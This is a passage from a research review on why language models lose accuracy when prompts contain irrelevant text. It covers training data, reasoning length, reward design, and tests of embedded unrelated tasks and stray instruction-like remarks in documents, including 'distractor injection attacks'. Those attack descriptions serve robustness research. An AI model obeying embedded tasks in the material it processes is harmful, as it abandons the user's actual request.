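| Ordinary steps | 72.3% | 48.7% | 23.6 points |
| Graph, no extra training | 74.2% | 61.1% | 13.1 points |
| Graph, after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 78.8% | 66.8% | 12.0 points |

Training raised accuracy overall, but almost all of the reduction in accuracy lost to irrelevant information came from the new format, which the model could follow with only a few examples in the prompt. Gemma could already sort many of the numbers correctly, and it did so more reliably when the format required a decision about each one. Shi and colleagues' results on GSM-IC were consistent with this.

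In a separate comparison, Al Nazi and colleagues fine-tuned 12-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of the model on graphs with and without labels marking the distractors. The labels raised the larger version's accuracy from 60.4% to 65.4% on problems with distractors, but only from 76.2% to 76.8% on problems without them. The smaller version gained 2.9 points with distractors and 0.1 without. The 3,000 training problems contained only about 630 unneeded quantities, so a modest number of examples can help if the solutions point out what to ignore.

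The two-rules argument needs a qualification because training data can affect both whether a model can recognize an irrelevant number and whether it checks for one without being asked. A larger accuracy drop does not show which of these the model lacks.

### Familiar problems with unfamiliar questions

Training can also mislead a model by making part of a prompt look familiar. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* uses the wording of well-known paradoxes in trivial questions. One draws on the Birthday Paradox, in which a group of 23 people has a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday. The question gives the same probability for a room of n people, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, and the probability is irrelevant.

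The test has 812 of these questions, and all but 92 also contain one, three, five or seven mathematical puzzles as additional distractors. The models tested included Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek R1, all from 2025. Their written reasoning often began with a comparison to a famous paradox, followed by an attempt to apply the complicated solution that the real paradox requires.

When the researchers requested particular reasoning lengths, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. They suggest that the extra puzzles made the paradox harder to recognize, so o3 turned to the simple question it had been asked. If models were generally weak to irrelevant text, more distractors should have lowered accuracy. The result suggests that some distractors are harmful because they resemble a problem whose solution the model has learned.

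The evidence for o3 is indirect, because outsiders cannot read its full reasoning. The question is also odd enough that someone who has just read about n people in a room might reasonably suspect that "how many rooms" is a slip for "how many people".

More recent models also respond strongly to familiar forms. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested nine models on questions that sound like riddles but have a plain, literal answer. The models looked for an inventive answer to these questions in 49.7% of trials, compared with 82.7% for genuine riddles, which were probably in their training data. However, some of these errors may reflect a sensible expectation about what the writer wants, as with the ambiguous no-op clauses, because a riddle's wording normally signals a trick.

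Models can also ignore information they need when a problem looks familiar. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) made small changes to the conditions of familiar elementary problems so that the usual solution no longer worked. The scores of leading models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini-high, often fell by more than 60%. The changes altered the correct answer, so they were not distractors. But a habit of using everything in the prompt does not easily explain the errors, because the models needed to pay more attention to the text.

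### Memorized answers and the accuracy drop

If a test problem was in a model's training data, the model may remember the answer. Akimitsu argues that the paired design avoids this difficulty because both versions contain the same task, so anything the model has memorized cancels out. This is true only if memory helps equally with and without the distractor.

Suppose a model can work out 80 of 100 clean problems, but only 60 when a distractor is added to each, a drop of 20 points. Now suppose it has also memorized the answers to 40 of the 100, which are about as hard as the rest. On the clean test, it gets those 40 right and solves 80% of the other 60, for a score of 88%. If it still recalls the 40 answers when a distractor is present, it scores 76%, and the drop shrinks to 12 points. If the distractor stops it from recognizing the memorized problems, it scores 60%, and the drop grows to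 28 points.

Two equally distractible models could therefore have quite different drops in accuracy if one of them was trained on the test problems. This is a greater concern for tests built on GSM8K, which has been public since 2021, than for Akimitsu's private economics problems. The direction of the error depends on the distractor. A single no-op clause probably leaves most of a familiar problem recognizable, so memorization would make the model look more resistant than it is. Adding seven puzzles to a famous paradox may hide it, so memorization would help only on the original version and make the model look more distractible than it is.

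### What this says about frontier models

The developers of models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do not publish their training mixtures. Yang and colleagues also lacked this information for the closed models they tested, so they could not tell whether a model resisted distractors because it had learned a general skill or because its training data happened to include similar problems.

Open data supports only part of the hypothesis. The counts from GSM8K, SOMADHAN and NuminaMath-CoT show that unneeded quantities are uncommon in some public collections of mathematics problems. But such collections are a small part of a large model's training data, which also includes web pages, conversations and other text full of details that don't matter to any particular question. The share of unneeded quantities in a few mathematics sets is therefore weak evidence of how much practice a model has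 had at ignoring irrelevant information.

In school mathematics, developers may have largely solved the problem that the hypothesis describes. Claude Opus 4.6 lost at most two points on the no-op clauses that passed the 2026 audit. Its developer may have added problems with distractors to the training data, or a larger model may have learned the better rule from the few exceptions already in that data. Public information is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

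The remaining large differences are in long documents, where the same argument would take a different form. If nearly every document in a model's question-answering data contains the answer, the data fit "answer from the document" and "answer from the document if it contains the answer" equally well. A hard negative, which looks relevant but lacks the answer, distinguishes the two rules. Gemini-2.5-Flash's loss of 46 points on MultihopRAG might be expected if it had learned to answer from whatever document it receives, but its loss of only five points on SealQA is harder to explain this way. Nobody has published how many of the training documents contain the answer, which is needed to check this explanation.

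The missing experiment is to train copies of a larger open model on data that differ only in how often a document lacks the answer, then test them on real search results.

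## Reasoning length: whether thinking longer helps or hurts

Longer reasoning could protect a model from a distractor by giving it more chances to catch a needless step in its plan, or make the damage worse by giving it more chances to return to a number it had already dismissed. If models differ in how long they reason, or in what they do with the extra length, this could explain some of the differences in sensitivity.

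A longer chain of reasoning is only one way to use more computation on a question. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) distinguishes it from writing several complete answers and choosing among them, and from searching through partly finished answers. On GSM-IC, taking the most common of 20 answers helped code-davinci-002 considerably, but this result does not show whether one longer chain would have helped.

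### What determines reasoning length

Training sets how long a model usually reasons. An outcome reward is the same for a correct answer after 500 reasoning tokens as after 5,000, so it gives the model no reason to stop early. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) make this argument mathematically in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*. In a simple case, a problem needs one successful step and each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 97% after five attempts and 99.9% after ten. Another attempt always raises the expected reward, so there is no best place to stop.

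The argument works only if the model cannot tell when it has succeeded. If it could, it would stop after two attempts on average and still earn the full reward. The argument also requires that extra reasoning never undo a correct answer, but a distractor might cause that.

A length penalty subtracts a small amount from the reward for each step. If each attempt in the example lowers the reward by 0.01, six attempts are best because the sixth adds 1.6 percentage points to the chance of success and the seventh adds only 0.8. Developers can also use an adaptive budget, which allows more reasoning on harder problems. Without any such limit, models may write far more than they need. Zhai and colleagues cut correct solutions short and made four models from 2025 answer immediately. On average, 61% to 93% of the models' steps were unnecessary.

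Users can influence length too, by choosing an effort level such as "low" or "high" or by setting a maximum number of reasoning tokens. The request doesn't always have much effect. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, sent the same limits to four models through OpenRouter and recorded the average number of reasoning tokens they used:

| Requested limit | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking version) |
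|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the limits and never came close to the larger ones. OpenRouter converted the limits for GPT-5.1 into effort levels, which barely changed the length of its answers. DeepSeek exceeded the 1,024 limit in 79% of calls. A study that reports only the requested budget may therefore be comparing answers of nearly the same length.

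### Counting an apple and an orange

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a 2025 study of that year's models, provides the best-known evidence that longer reasoning can hurt. Besides the famous paradoxes, it uses simple counting questions. A prompt might begin by telling the model that it has an apple and an orange, and end by asking how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. Between the statement and the question are one to five distractors, either statements with numbers, such as probabilities, or Python snippets that suggest another way to count. There are 2,500 questions for each kind of distractor.

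The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. First, they set a reasoning budget, prompting Claude and the open models with phrases such as "think harder" and a token limit, and using the built-in effort levels for OpenAI's models. Second, they let each model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to every question, and ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning.

With numerical distractors, Claude Opus 4 scored close to 100% when it reasoned little or not at all, but only about 85% to 90% when it reasoned at length, whether it chose that length or had it set. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 fell from about 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest when it chose its own length, but showed no such drop when the length was set. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, possibly in part because it wrote less on these questions.

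When the distractor was Python code, Opus 4's accuracy fell to about 80% as its assigned reasoning budget grew. DeepSeek R1's accuracy barely changed, while o3's started lower but improved with more reasoning.

The written reasoning suggests how the errors happened. It often began with the irrelevant details, moved to the simple answer, then returned to the details and ended with a wrong answer. The models also tried to use everything in the prompt, like a model that has learned to use every number in a school problem.

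These questions all contained distractors, so the results do not show how much the distractors reduced accuracy at each reasoning length. The distractors probably caused the errors, though, because a model is unlikely to miscount an apple and an orange without them. Longer reasoning did little harm on ordinary school mathematics, including GSM-IC, so it does not always reduce accuracy.

A second task asked models to predict 500 students' grades from details such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 to the actual grades. As its assigned reasoning budget grew, Claude Opus 4 relied less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. This problem largely went away when the prompt included 8 or 16 example students with their grades. The other models gave mixed results, and Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning.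 Sleep and stress are also not strictly distractors, because someone predicting a grade could reasonably consider them.

### When confusion causes both length and error

A long answer may be wrong because the model reasoned for too long, or because it became confused early on, which made it both write more and answer incorrectly. In the second case, stopping it sooner would not have helped.

In this invented example, the length of an answer has no effect on its accuracy. A model answers 1,000 times and gets confused in half of those attempts. It is right 90% of the time when it isn't confused and 40% of the time when it is, regardless of how much it writes. But confusion makes a long answer more likely.

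| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Not confused | 400 answers, 90% correct | 100 answers, 90% correct |
| Confused | 100 answers, 40% correct | 400 answers, 40% correct |
| All | 500 answers, 80% correct | 500 answers, 50% correct |

Long answers score 30 points lower, although making any particular answer longer or shorter wouldn't change its score. Ranking several answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't solve the problem because the model may still get confused in one attempt and not in another.

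Now suppose researchers assign a short or long budget at random before the model starts. Each group of 500 would contain about 250 confused attempts, so both would score 65%. The false effect disappears because the model's confusion no longer determines which group an answer belongs to. The objection is therefore more serious when the model chooses its own reasoning length than when researchers assign a budget.

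DeepSeek R1's fall in accuracy from 70% to 30% is weak evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because it disappeared when the researchers assigned the reasoning budget. However, the assigned budgets may have changed R1's reasoning length too little to show an effect, as Kraishan's later figures suggest. The evidence from Claude Opus 4 is stronger because its accuracy fell both with and without assigned budgets.

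Even assigning a reasoning budget changes more than the length of the reasoning. A request to think very hard about a trivial question may suggest that the question contains a trick, and the model might start looking for one, as a person might. This could partly explain the decline in Opus 4.

On logic puzzles in the same study, Opus 4's results depended on how its reasoning length was set. Its longer answers were less accurate when it chose the length itself, but when the researchers assigned the length, its accuracy rose, fell and then recovered as the length increased. DeepSeek R1 did worse with longer reasoning even on the largest puzzles, which had no distracting clues, so a link between length and error does not by itself show that a model was distracted.

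### Later tests of larger budgets

In an experiment from October 2026, Kraishan tested whether more reasoning makes models less sensitive to details that should not affect a decision. The experiment used 30 short management scenarios, each in two versions. In five of them, for example, one version included an irrelevant number (an "anchor") that might pull the model's estimate toward it. The scenarios have no correct answer, so Kraishan measured how far the added detail shifted a model's choice.

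The anchors moved the models' choices by an average of 16% of the response scale. More reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect of the added details in any of the four models. In GPT-5.1 it slightly increased the effect, but that comparison was mostly between no reasoning and about 117 tokens of reasoning. Asking models to restate every number before answering slightly reduced the anchor's effect in all five scenarios, but five scenarios were too few for a significant result. The experiment also provides little evidence about very long reasoning, because average lengths stayed below about 3,400 tokens.

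*SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested effort levels on questions for which web searches return conflicting or unhelpful pages. Its hardest set has 111 questions, chosen because several other models had repeatedly failed them. The table gives the number each model answered correctly, calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
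| o3-mini | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| o4-mini | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| o3 | 13 | 19 | 16 |

Pham and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning may amplify misleading information. But o4-mini answered only two fewer questions correctly at high effort than at low, and o3 did better at high effort. These results show no large, reliable gain from more effort, but they don't establish that it did harm. GPT-5 reached 43.2% at its best effort level, far above the older models, so differences between models mattered much more than differences in effort. Some of the search results contradict the correct answer, so not all of them are distractors in the strict sense.

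### Do distractors make models reason longer?

If distractors cause errors by leading a model into long digressions, adding one should increase the number of reasoning tokens. Akimitsu checked this in the economics experiment. Among the 17 models that reason by default, the irrelevant passage changed the number of reasoning tokens by about -1%, with a margin of error of roughly 10%, yet accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points. The five models with no reasoning mode wrote about 13% less when the passage was present, and they also did worse.

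Reasoning could have become longer on some problems and shorter on others, which the average would not show. But the average rules out a large general increase, so longer reasoning probably did not cause most of the accuracy loss in this experiment.

Lee and colleagues found a different pattern in NoisyBench when they sorted pairs of questions and distractors into five groups by similarity. Models used more reasoning tokens and gave fewer correct answers when the distractor was more similar to the question. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers, so prompt length alone does not explain the extra reasoning. Lee and colleagues think models use the extra tokens to check whether the similar text is useful.

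They describe this as inverse scaling, but the comparison changes the distractor rather than the amount of reasoning. A text that resembles the question could make a model reason longer and answer incorrectly, just as confusion does in the invented example. The most similar group may also contain more hard negatives, and the least similar group more random documents, so the groups may differ in more than similarity.

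Irrelevant text can also make reasoning shorter, as the Shakespeare passages did for Qwen3.5-27B in the experiment by Rodionov and colleagues. Across experiments, lower accuracy with distractors has accompanied longer reasoning, shorter reasoning and no clear change in length, so no single explanation based on length fits all three results.

### Long answers as a warning sign

Length may help predict an error even when it does not cause one. For each of four models, Zhai and colleagues collected 450 answers to competition mathematics problems without distractors and sorted them into ten groups by length.

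| Model | Accuracy in its best group | Accuracy in its longest group |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.3% | 44.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.1% | 24.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 100.0% | 84.4% |

Harder problems tend to produce longer answers, which explains at least part of every decline. Zhai and colleagues suggest that an unusually long answer from the two R1 models is a sign of difficulty, while the two Qwen models produce long answers by default. If so, the same number of extra tokens can indicate difficulty in one model but not in another.

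The token limit is another possible explanation. Zhai and colleagues report a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, but the longest group of Qwen3 answers averaged 8,898 words, which would normally exceed it. The limit may have applied to only some of the models. If it cut off long answers from the R1 models but not the Qwen models, it would produce the same difference between them.

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) tested whether models lose correct answers by continuing to reason. They stopped each chain of reasoning at many points and asked the model to answer immediately. They mainly tested models that work with images, and they did not add distractors. On a set of questions about diagrams, VL-Rethinker's final answer was correct 83.6% of the time. It would have scored 90.7% if it had always stopped at the first point where it could give the correct answer,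 so in about 7% of cases it had the right answer and then lost it.

Nobody could achieve that higher score in practice, because choosing the stopping point requires knowing the answer. The method also counts a lucky guess along the way as a correct answer that the model later lost. Simply stopping earlier saved tokens but did not prevent the model from losing correct answers.

Thinking longer can also turn wrong answers into right ones, and a model can gain many more correct answers this way than it loses. VL-Rethinker scored 82.4% on the diagrams without any written reasoning, so reasoning helped slightly overall. On a set of visual mathematics problems, reasoning raised the score of another model, R1-VL, from 26.2% to 52.8%.

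### Reasoning models and the models they came from

Reasoning models usually write more than the models they were trained from, so comparing the two is another way to study the effect of length. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, using 506 questions about images. They added true but irrelevant information to each image, and people checked that it did not change the answer.

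When Sun and colleagues tested models with irrelevant content, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has no special reasoning training, lost 6.3 points. Five reasoning models built from it lost between 8.1 and 12.8. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points, while its reasoning version lost 4.0. The reasoning models held up about as well as the originals against blur and other ordinary image damage, so their extra weakness seems specific to irrelevant content. With 506 questions, some of the individual gaps could be due to chance, but the reasoning model lost more in all six comparisons.

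The reasoning models generally mentioned the distractor more often, and all the models mentioned it more often in wrong answers than in correct ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that the distractor enters the reasoning and misdirects it. But mentioning the distractor is not always harmful, since a model may mention it in order to dismiss it. Of the five models built from Qwen2.5-VL, MMR1 mentioned the distractor most often, in 31.4% of its answers, yet lost the least accuracy. Vision-R1 mentioned it in 19.0%, the same share as the original model, and lost 11.1 points.

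Akimitsu found no comparable weakness in text, where models with no reasoning mode lost 2.5 points more than models that reason by default. The margin of error on that difference was about six points either way, so reasoning could offer some protection or do slight harm. Neither study varied the reasoning length of a single model, so any effect could come from other differences between the models.

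Reasoning also affected how often the models changed their answers. When Akimitsu repeated the same question, the passage made models that reason by default slightly less consistent, while those with no reasoning mode more often repeated the same wrong answer. Asking several times and comparing the answers may therefore reveal more of the errors in a reasoning model than in one without a reasoning mode.

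### Can length explain the differences between models?

A model whose accuracy drops more when irrelevant text is added can still be the more accurate one with that text present. With the passage included, the models that reason by default answered 55.1% of Akimitsu's problems correctly, compared with 30.4% for those with no reasoning mode. Most of this advantage existed without the passage. On a problem that needs many steps, turning off reasoning to avoid distraction could reduce accuracy far more than the distraction would.

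Longer reasoning seems most likely to hurt when the question is trivial and the distractor gives the model something to calculate. Claude Opus 4 could count the apple and the orange immediately, so further reasoning could do little except introduce errors. These conditions are narrow, and the evidence comes from models from 2025. None of these studies repeats the counting test on a model released in late 2026, so it is unclear whether the newest models still have this weakness.

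Reasoning length might explain part of the gap between Claude Opus 4 and o3 on the counting questions with numerical distractors, where o3 wrote less and its accuracy stayed steadier. But when the distractor was Python code, longer reasoning made Opus 4 less accurate and o3 more accurate. Length alone should have changed both models' accuracy in the same direction, so they must also have used the extra reasoning differently.

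Reasoning length also doesn't easily explain DeepSeek-R1-0528's results on MultihopRAG, where a random document lowered its accuracy far more than a hard negative did. Lee and colleagues found that distractors more similar to the question tend to produce longer reasoning, so if length explained the loss, the hard negative should have lowered accuracy more. This is only an indirect test, because they do not report reasoning length for each of these results.

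In SealQA, too, reliance on the prompt explains more than reasoning length does. On a set of 254 questions, adding search results lowered DeepSeek-R1's score from 22.4% to 11.0% but raised that of Qwen3-235B, also a reasoning model, from 4.3% to 11.4%. DeepSeek's losses were largest on questions whose answers never change, which it had answered best from memory. It seems to have relied on unhelpful pages over correct knowledge, while Qwen had much less knowledge to lose.

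## Reward design: what reinforcement learning rewards

A model can reach the right answer even when part of its reasoning relies on irrelevant text. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so it reinforces that part too. If developers reward different things, their models could be equally accurate on tasks without irrelevant text and still respond differently when it is present.

### How GRPO turns rewards into training

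Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method from 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward - group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens in a step that used a distractor. The method also limits how much the model can change in one update and how far it can move from its starting point.

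Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the version of Janet's egg problem with the bulk discount that no customer can get. It gives the correct answer, $18, four times. In two of those attempts, it ignores the discount. In the other two, it applies the discount, gets $15.30, and goes back to $18 only because a whole number looks more plausible.

An outcome reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for the two correct answers that ignored the discount raises the mean to 0.625 and the standard deviation to about 0.65.

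| Answer | Outcome reward | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ignored the discount (2) | 1 | +1 | 1.5 | +1.35 |
| Correct, used the discount (2) | 1 | +1 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong (4) | 0 | -1 | 0 | -0.96 |

With the outcome reward alone, training favors all four correct answers equally. The bonus creates a difference between them, but the two that used the discount still have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely.

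The bonus has a larger effect when all eight answers are correct. The outcome reward then gives every answer the same score, so without the bonus the model would learn nothing from the group. If four of the eight earn the bonus, their advantage is +1 and the advantage of the other four is -1.

An outcome reward can also teach a model to ignore distractors without any bonus. Suppose the four wrong answers were wrong because they applied the discount. The six answers that used it have an average advantage of -0.33, while the two that ignored it have +1. This works only if the training prompts contain distractors and if relying on them usually leads to a wrong answer. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) supports the second condition. Two models from 2024 learned less from an outcome reward when the wrong options in a multiple-choice question were so weak that even flawed reasoning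 could reject them.

### The training comparison in NoisyBench

Lee and colleagues trained three open models from 2025 on NoisyInstruct, their dataset of noisy prompts. It covers mathematics, coding, science, conversation, safety and several languages. Each question comes with a distractor, a hint, both or neither. A hint is useful background that does not contain the answer.

They compared four methods:

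- prompting, with a format designed to help models find relevant passages in long material
- supervised fine-tuning on outputs that give both the useful information and the answer
- GRPO with a reward for a correct final answer in a valid format
- the same GRPO training with an added Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE)

To earn the RARE reward, the model must copy or paraphrase the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning. A judge model compares that part with a reference passage and gives a reward of 1 or 0. RARE therefore rewards the model for finding useful information but doesn't directly reward it for ignoring the rest.

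The table gives average scores with distractors present. They are harmonic means over the eleven datasets, so one very low score can dominate them.

| Model and distractor | Untrained | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Outcome reward | Outcome reward + RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random document | 35.7 | 34.8 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, random chat | 34.8 | 32.6 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
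| Qwen3-4B, hard negative | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random document | 11.6 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random chat | 23.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, hard negative | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random document | 45.5 | 45.6 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random chat | 49.4 | 48.6 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
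| Qwen3-30B-A3B, hard negative | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

One of these figures corrects an error in the paper. For Qwen3-4B with random documents and RARE, the paper reports an average of 55.5, a gain of 55%, but the harmonic mean of the eleven scores in that row is 44.6, a gain of 25%.

RARE gave the best average in all nine rows, but the outcome reward alone also beat the untrained model in eight of them. The exception was the DeepSeek model with random chats. Outcome-only reinforcement learning therefore did better than the paper's summary suggests, since the summary lists it among the methods that fail to ensure robustness.

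The outcome reward's contribution is clearer in ordinary averages. With hard negatives, the outcome reward raised the DeepSeek model's average by 12.9 points and Qwen3-4B's by 6.4. Adding RARE raised them by only another 2.7 and 2.1 points. Across all nine rows, adding RARE to the outcome reward raised the average by 0.3 to 3.7 points.

The largest percentage gain in the comparison, 306% for the DeepSeek model with hard negatives and RARE, falls to 58% when calculated with an ordinary average.

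### What the comparison leaves uncertain

The training comparison includes accuracy with distractors but not the accuracy drop they cause. Lee and colleagues found that training with RARE also raised clean accuracy. Some of the gain with distractors may therefore come from general improvement, which could leave the drop unchanged.

The untrained Qwen models also scored differently in the training experiments than in NoisyBench's main results. On AIME25 competition problems with a random document, Qwen3-4B scored 60.0% in the main results, but in the training experiments it scored 18.7% before training and only 28.8% after training with RARE. Lee and colleagues may have used another version of the model or other settings, so the gains do not show how much RARE would help the stronger model in the main results.

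Small group sizes may also contribute to RARE's advantage. Lee and colleagues sampled only three answers per prompt. If a model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the three answers will be all correct or all wrong in about 52% of groups, and the outcome reward will provide no training signal in those groups. With eight answers, this would happen in about 17% of groups. RARE can give different rewards to answers that are equally right or wrong, so it may have helped partly by making more of the groups useful for training. Larger groups might reduce its advantage.

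Lee and colleagues argue instead that an outcome reward cannot distinguish a wrong answer caused by a distractor from one caused by missing knowledge, and that it also rewards correct answers that come from memory instead of the prompt. They found that the share of distracted reasoning fell during training with RARE. This supports their explanation but does not rule out an effect of group size, because more frequent learning signals could also have reduced distraction.

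The gains did carry over to longer prompts. Training prompts had at most 4,096 tokens, while most distractors in NoisyBench are longer than 12,000.

### Why fine-tuning failed here but not elsewhere

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average in eight of the nine rows, although the examples showed the model which information was useful. Lee and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities a model already had. The Qwen3-30B-A3B results fit this explanation. With random documents, the model's AIME25 score fell from 60.1% to 38.4%. A stronger tendency to use irrelevant text would not easily explain this loss of mathematical ability.

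The measured damage to the DeepSeek model depends partly on which average is used. With random documents, the harmonic mean fell from 11.6 to 8.9, but the ordinary average rose from 36.2% to 41.3%.

Other fine-tuning experiments worked much better. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on problems with distractors, which nearly eliminated the accuracy drop that distractors caused. *GSM-Noise* (2026) describes training models to clean up a noisy mathematics problem before solving it, with gains of 4% to 13% from supervised fine-tuning and 3% to 25% from reinforcement learning. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 5,100 examples in which a model kept to its main task despite an unrelated task in the prompt. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on knowledge questions accompanied by an unrelated task rose from 4.5% to 55.8%.

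Strong reasoning models wrote the examples for that last experiment, and the researchers kept only correct answers that showed no sign of distraction. Whether fine-tuning helps may therefore depend on the quality of the examples. The test also used the same types of embedded task as the training, which makes it easier to do well on than NoisyBench's eleven datasets.

### Rewarding the use of evidence

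Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, provide another comparison between an outcome reward and a reward for using evidence. Their models quote passages from a long document as they reason. A separate copy of Qwen3-4B, which does not change during training, measures how surprising each quotation is with and without the document and question:

reward = 1 - (surprise with document and question) / (surprise without them)

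Surprise here is the average negative log probability of the quotation's tokens. If it falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when the model is given the document and question, the reward is 0.85. A common phrase that was already easy to predict gets a smaller reward. Unlike RARE, this reward doesn't need a reference passage to identify the useful information.

The test was LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents. An outcome reward raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B from 26.6% to 32.8%, and adding the reward for quotations raised it to 36.2%. For Qwen3-4B, the corresponding scores were 25.7%, 30.4% and 35.4%. Prompting the 8B model to quote passages without rewarding it for doing so gave only 31.8%, so the prompt alone does not explain the gain. With 503 questions, each score has a standard error of about two points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, although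 both models improved.

In a test where one fact was hidden in unrelated material, the 8B model trained with the extra reward quoted irrelevant passages about as often as the model trained on outcomes alone. Irrelevant quotations can earn a positive reward because seeing a document makes any sentence from it easier to predict. Relevant quotations earned more in Yu and colleagues' controlled comparisons, but the method seems to improve a model's use of evidence more than its ability to ignore irrelevant text.

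### OLMo 2 before and after reinforcement learning

These experiments included distractors or long documents in the training prompts. Much reinforcement learning instead uses ordinary problems with checkable answers, and this training might make a model more distractible as a side effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with two versions of OLMo-2-7B, an open model from the end of 2024 that is now a historical case. The earlier version had been through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers. The later version is the same model after further reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Both versions answered mathematics problems and general knowledge questions, with and without an unrelated task embedded in the prompt. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

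| Embedded task | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Knowledge, before | Knowledge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 32.5 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| Arithmetic | 12.4 | 9.8 | 9.7 | 0.7 |
| Code | 31.4 | 29.0 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| Symbol matching | 19.5 | 18.8 | 17.0 | 4.7 |
| Competition mathematics | 17.4 | 14.0 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Logic puzzle | 13.8 | 9.6 | 6.3 | 0.9 |

The column labels in the published comparison contradict its caption and text. The model's technical report, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), gives mathematics scores of 30.3% before the final stage and 32.5% after it, so the labels must have been swapped.

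After reinforcement learning, the model did slightly better on clean tasks and worse with every embedded task. The knowledge test has about 3,000 questions, so its differences are too large to be sampling error. The mathematics test has only 500 problems, and its differences of 0.7 to 4.2 points are less certain. The clean mathematics scores are identical to those in the technical report. If Zhang and colleagues copied them, the clean and altered tests may have used different settings, which would make the accuracy drops between them unreliable. Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning on the same embedded task would still be valid.

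Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards persistence, so the model also persists with the irrelevant task. The training prompts listed in the technical report included school mathematics, competition mathematics and instructions with constraints that a program can check. Rewarding a model for satisfying every constraint in a prompt could also make it more likely to carry out an embedded task. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

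Because the later version started from the earlier one, this pair is better evidence than a comparison between two developers' models. It shows that this training stage can greatly reduce accuracy with embedded tasks while leaving clean accuracy almost unchanged. It cannot show whether the reward, the choice of prompts or chance caused the drop, or whether a larger model would respond the same way. The training also used proximal policy optimization, an older method that trains a separate model to predict the reward instead of comparing answers within a group.

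Other tests of these models do not show a general decline. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measures how often the same versions of OLMo-2-7B fail to recall information from the prompt. Out of 400 trials, failures fell from 194 in the base model to 58 after supervised fine-tuning and 49 after preference training, then barely changed after reinforcement learning, at 48. In a newer Olmo model trained with GRPO only to write code, however, recall accuracy fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 training steps.

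The effect of reinforcement learning on OLMo 3 also depended on what the test measured. According to *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), the model became better at distinguishing coherent from incoherent research methods during this training, but its ability to tell sound statistics from fabricated ones stayed close to zero at every stage.

### Text that looks like an instruction

An embedded task is a request for the model to do something, while most distractors only contain information. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistractionIF, a test of how models handle stray text that looks like a request but has no malicious purpose.

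The user asks the model to translate, edit, summarize or otherwise process a document. The document contains three leftover remarks, such as an editor's comment or "Output as JSON" copied from a software screen. The model should treat these remarks as part of the text and carry out only the user's request. A checklist covers the main task, each of the three remarks and the format of the answer, and the model passes only if it satisfies all five items.

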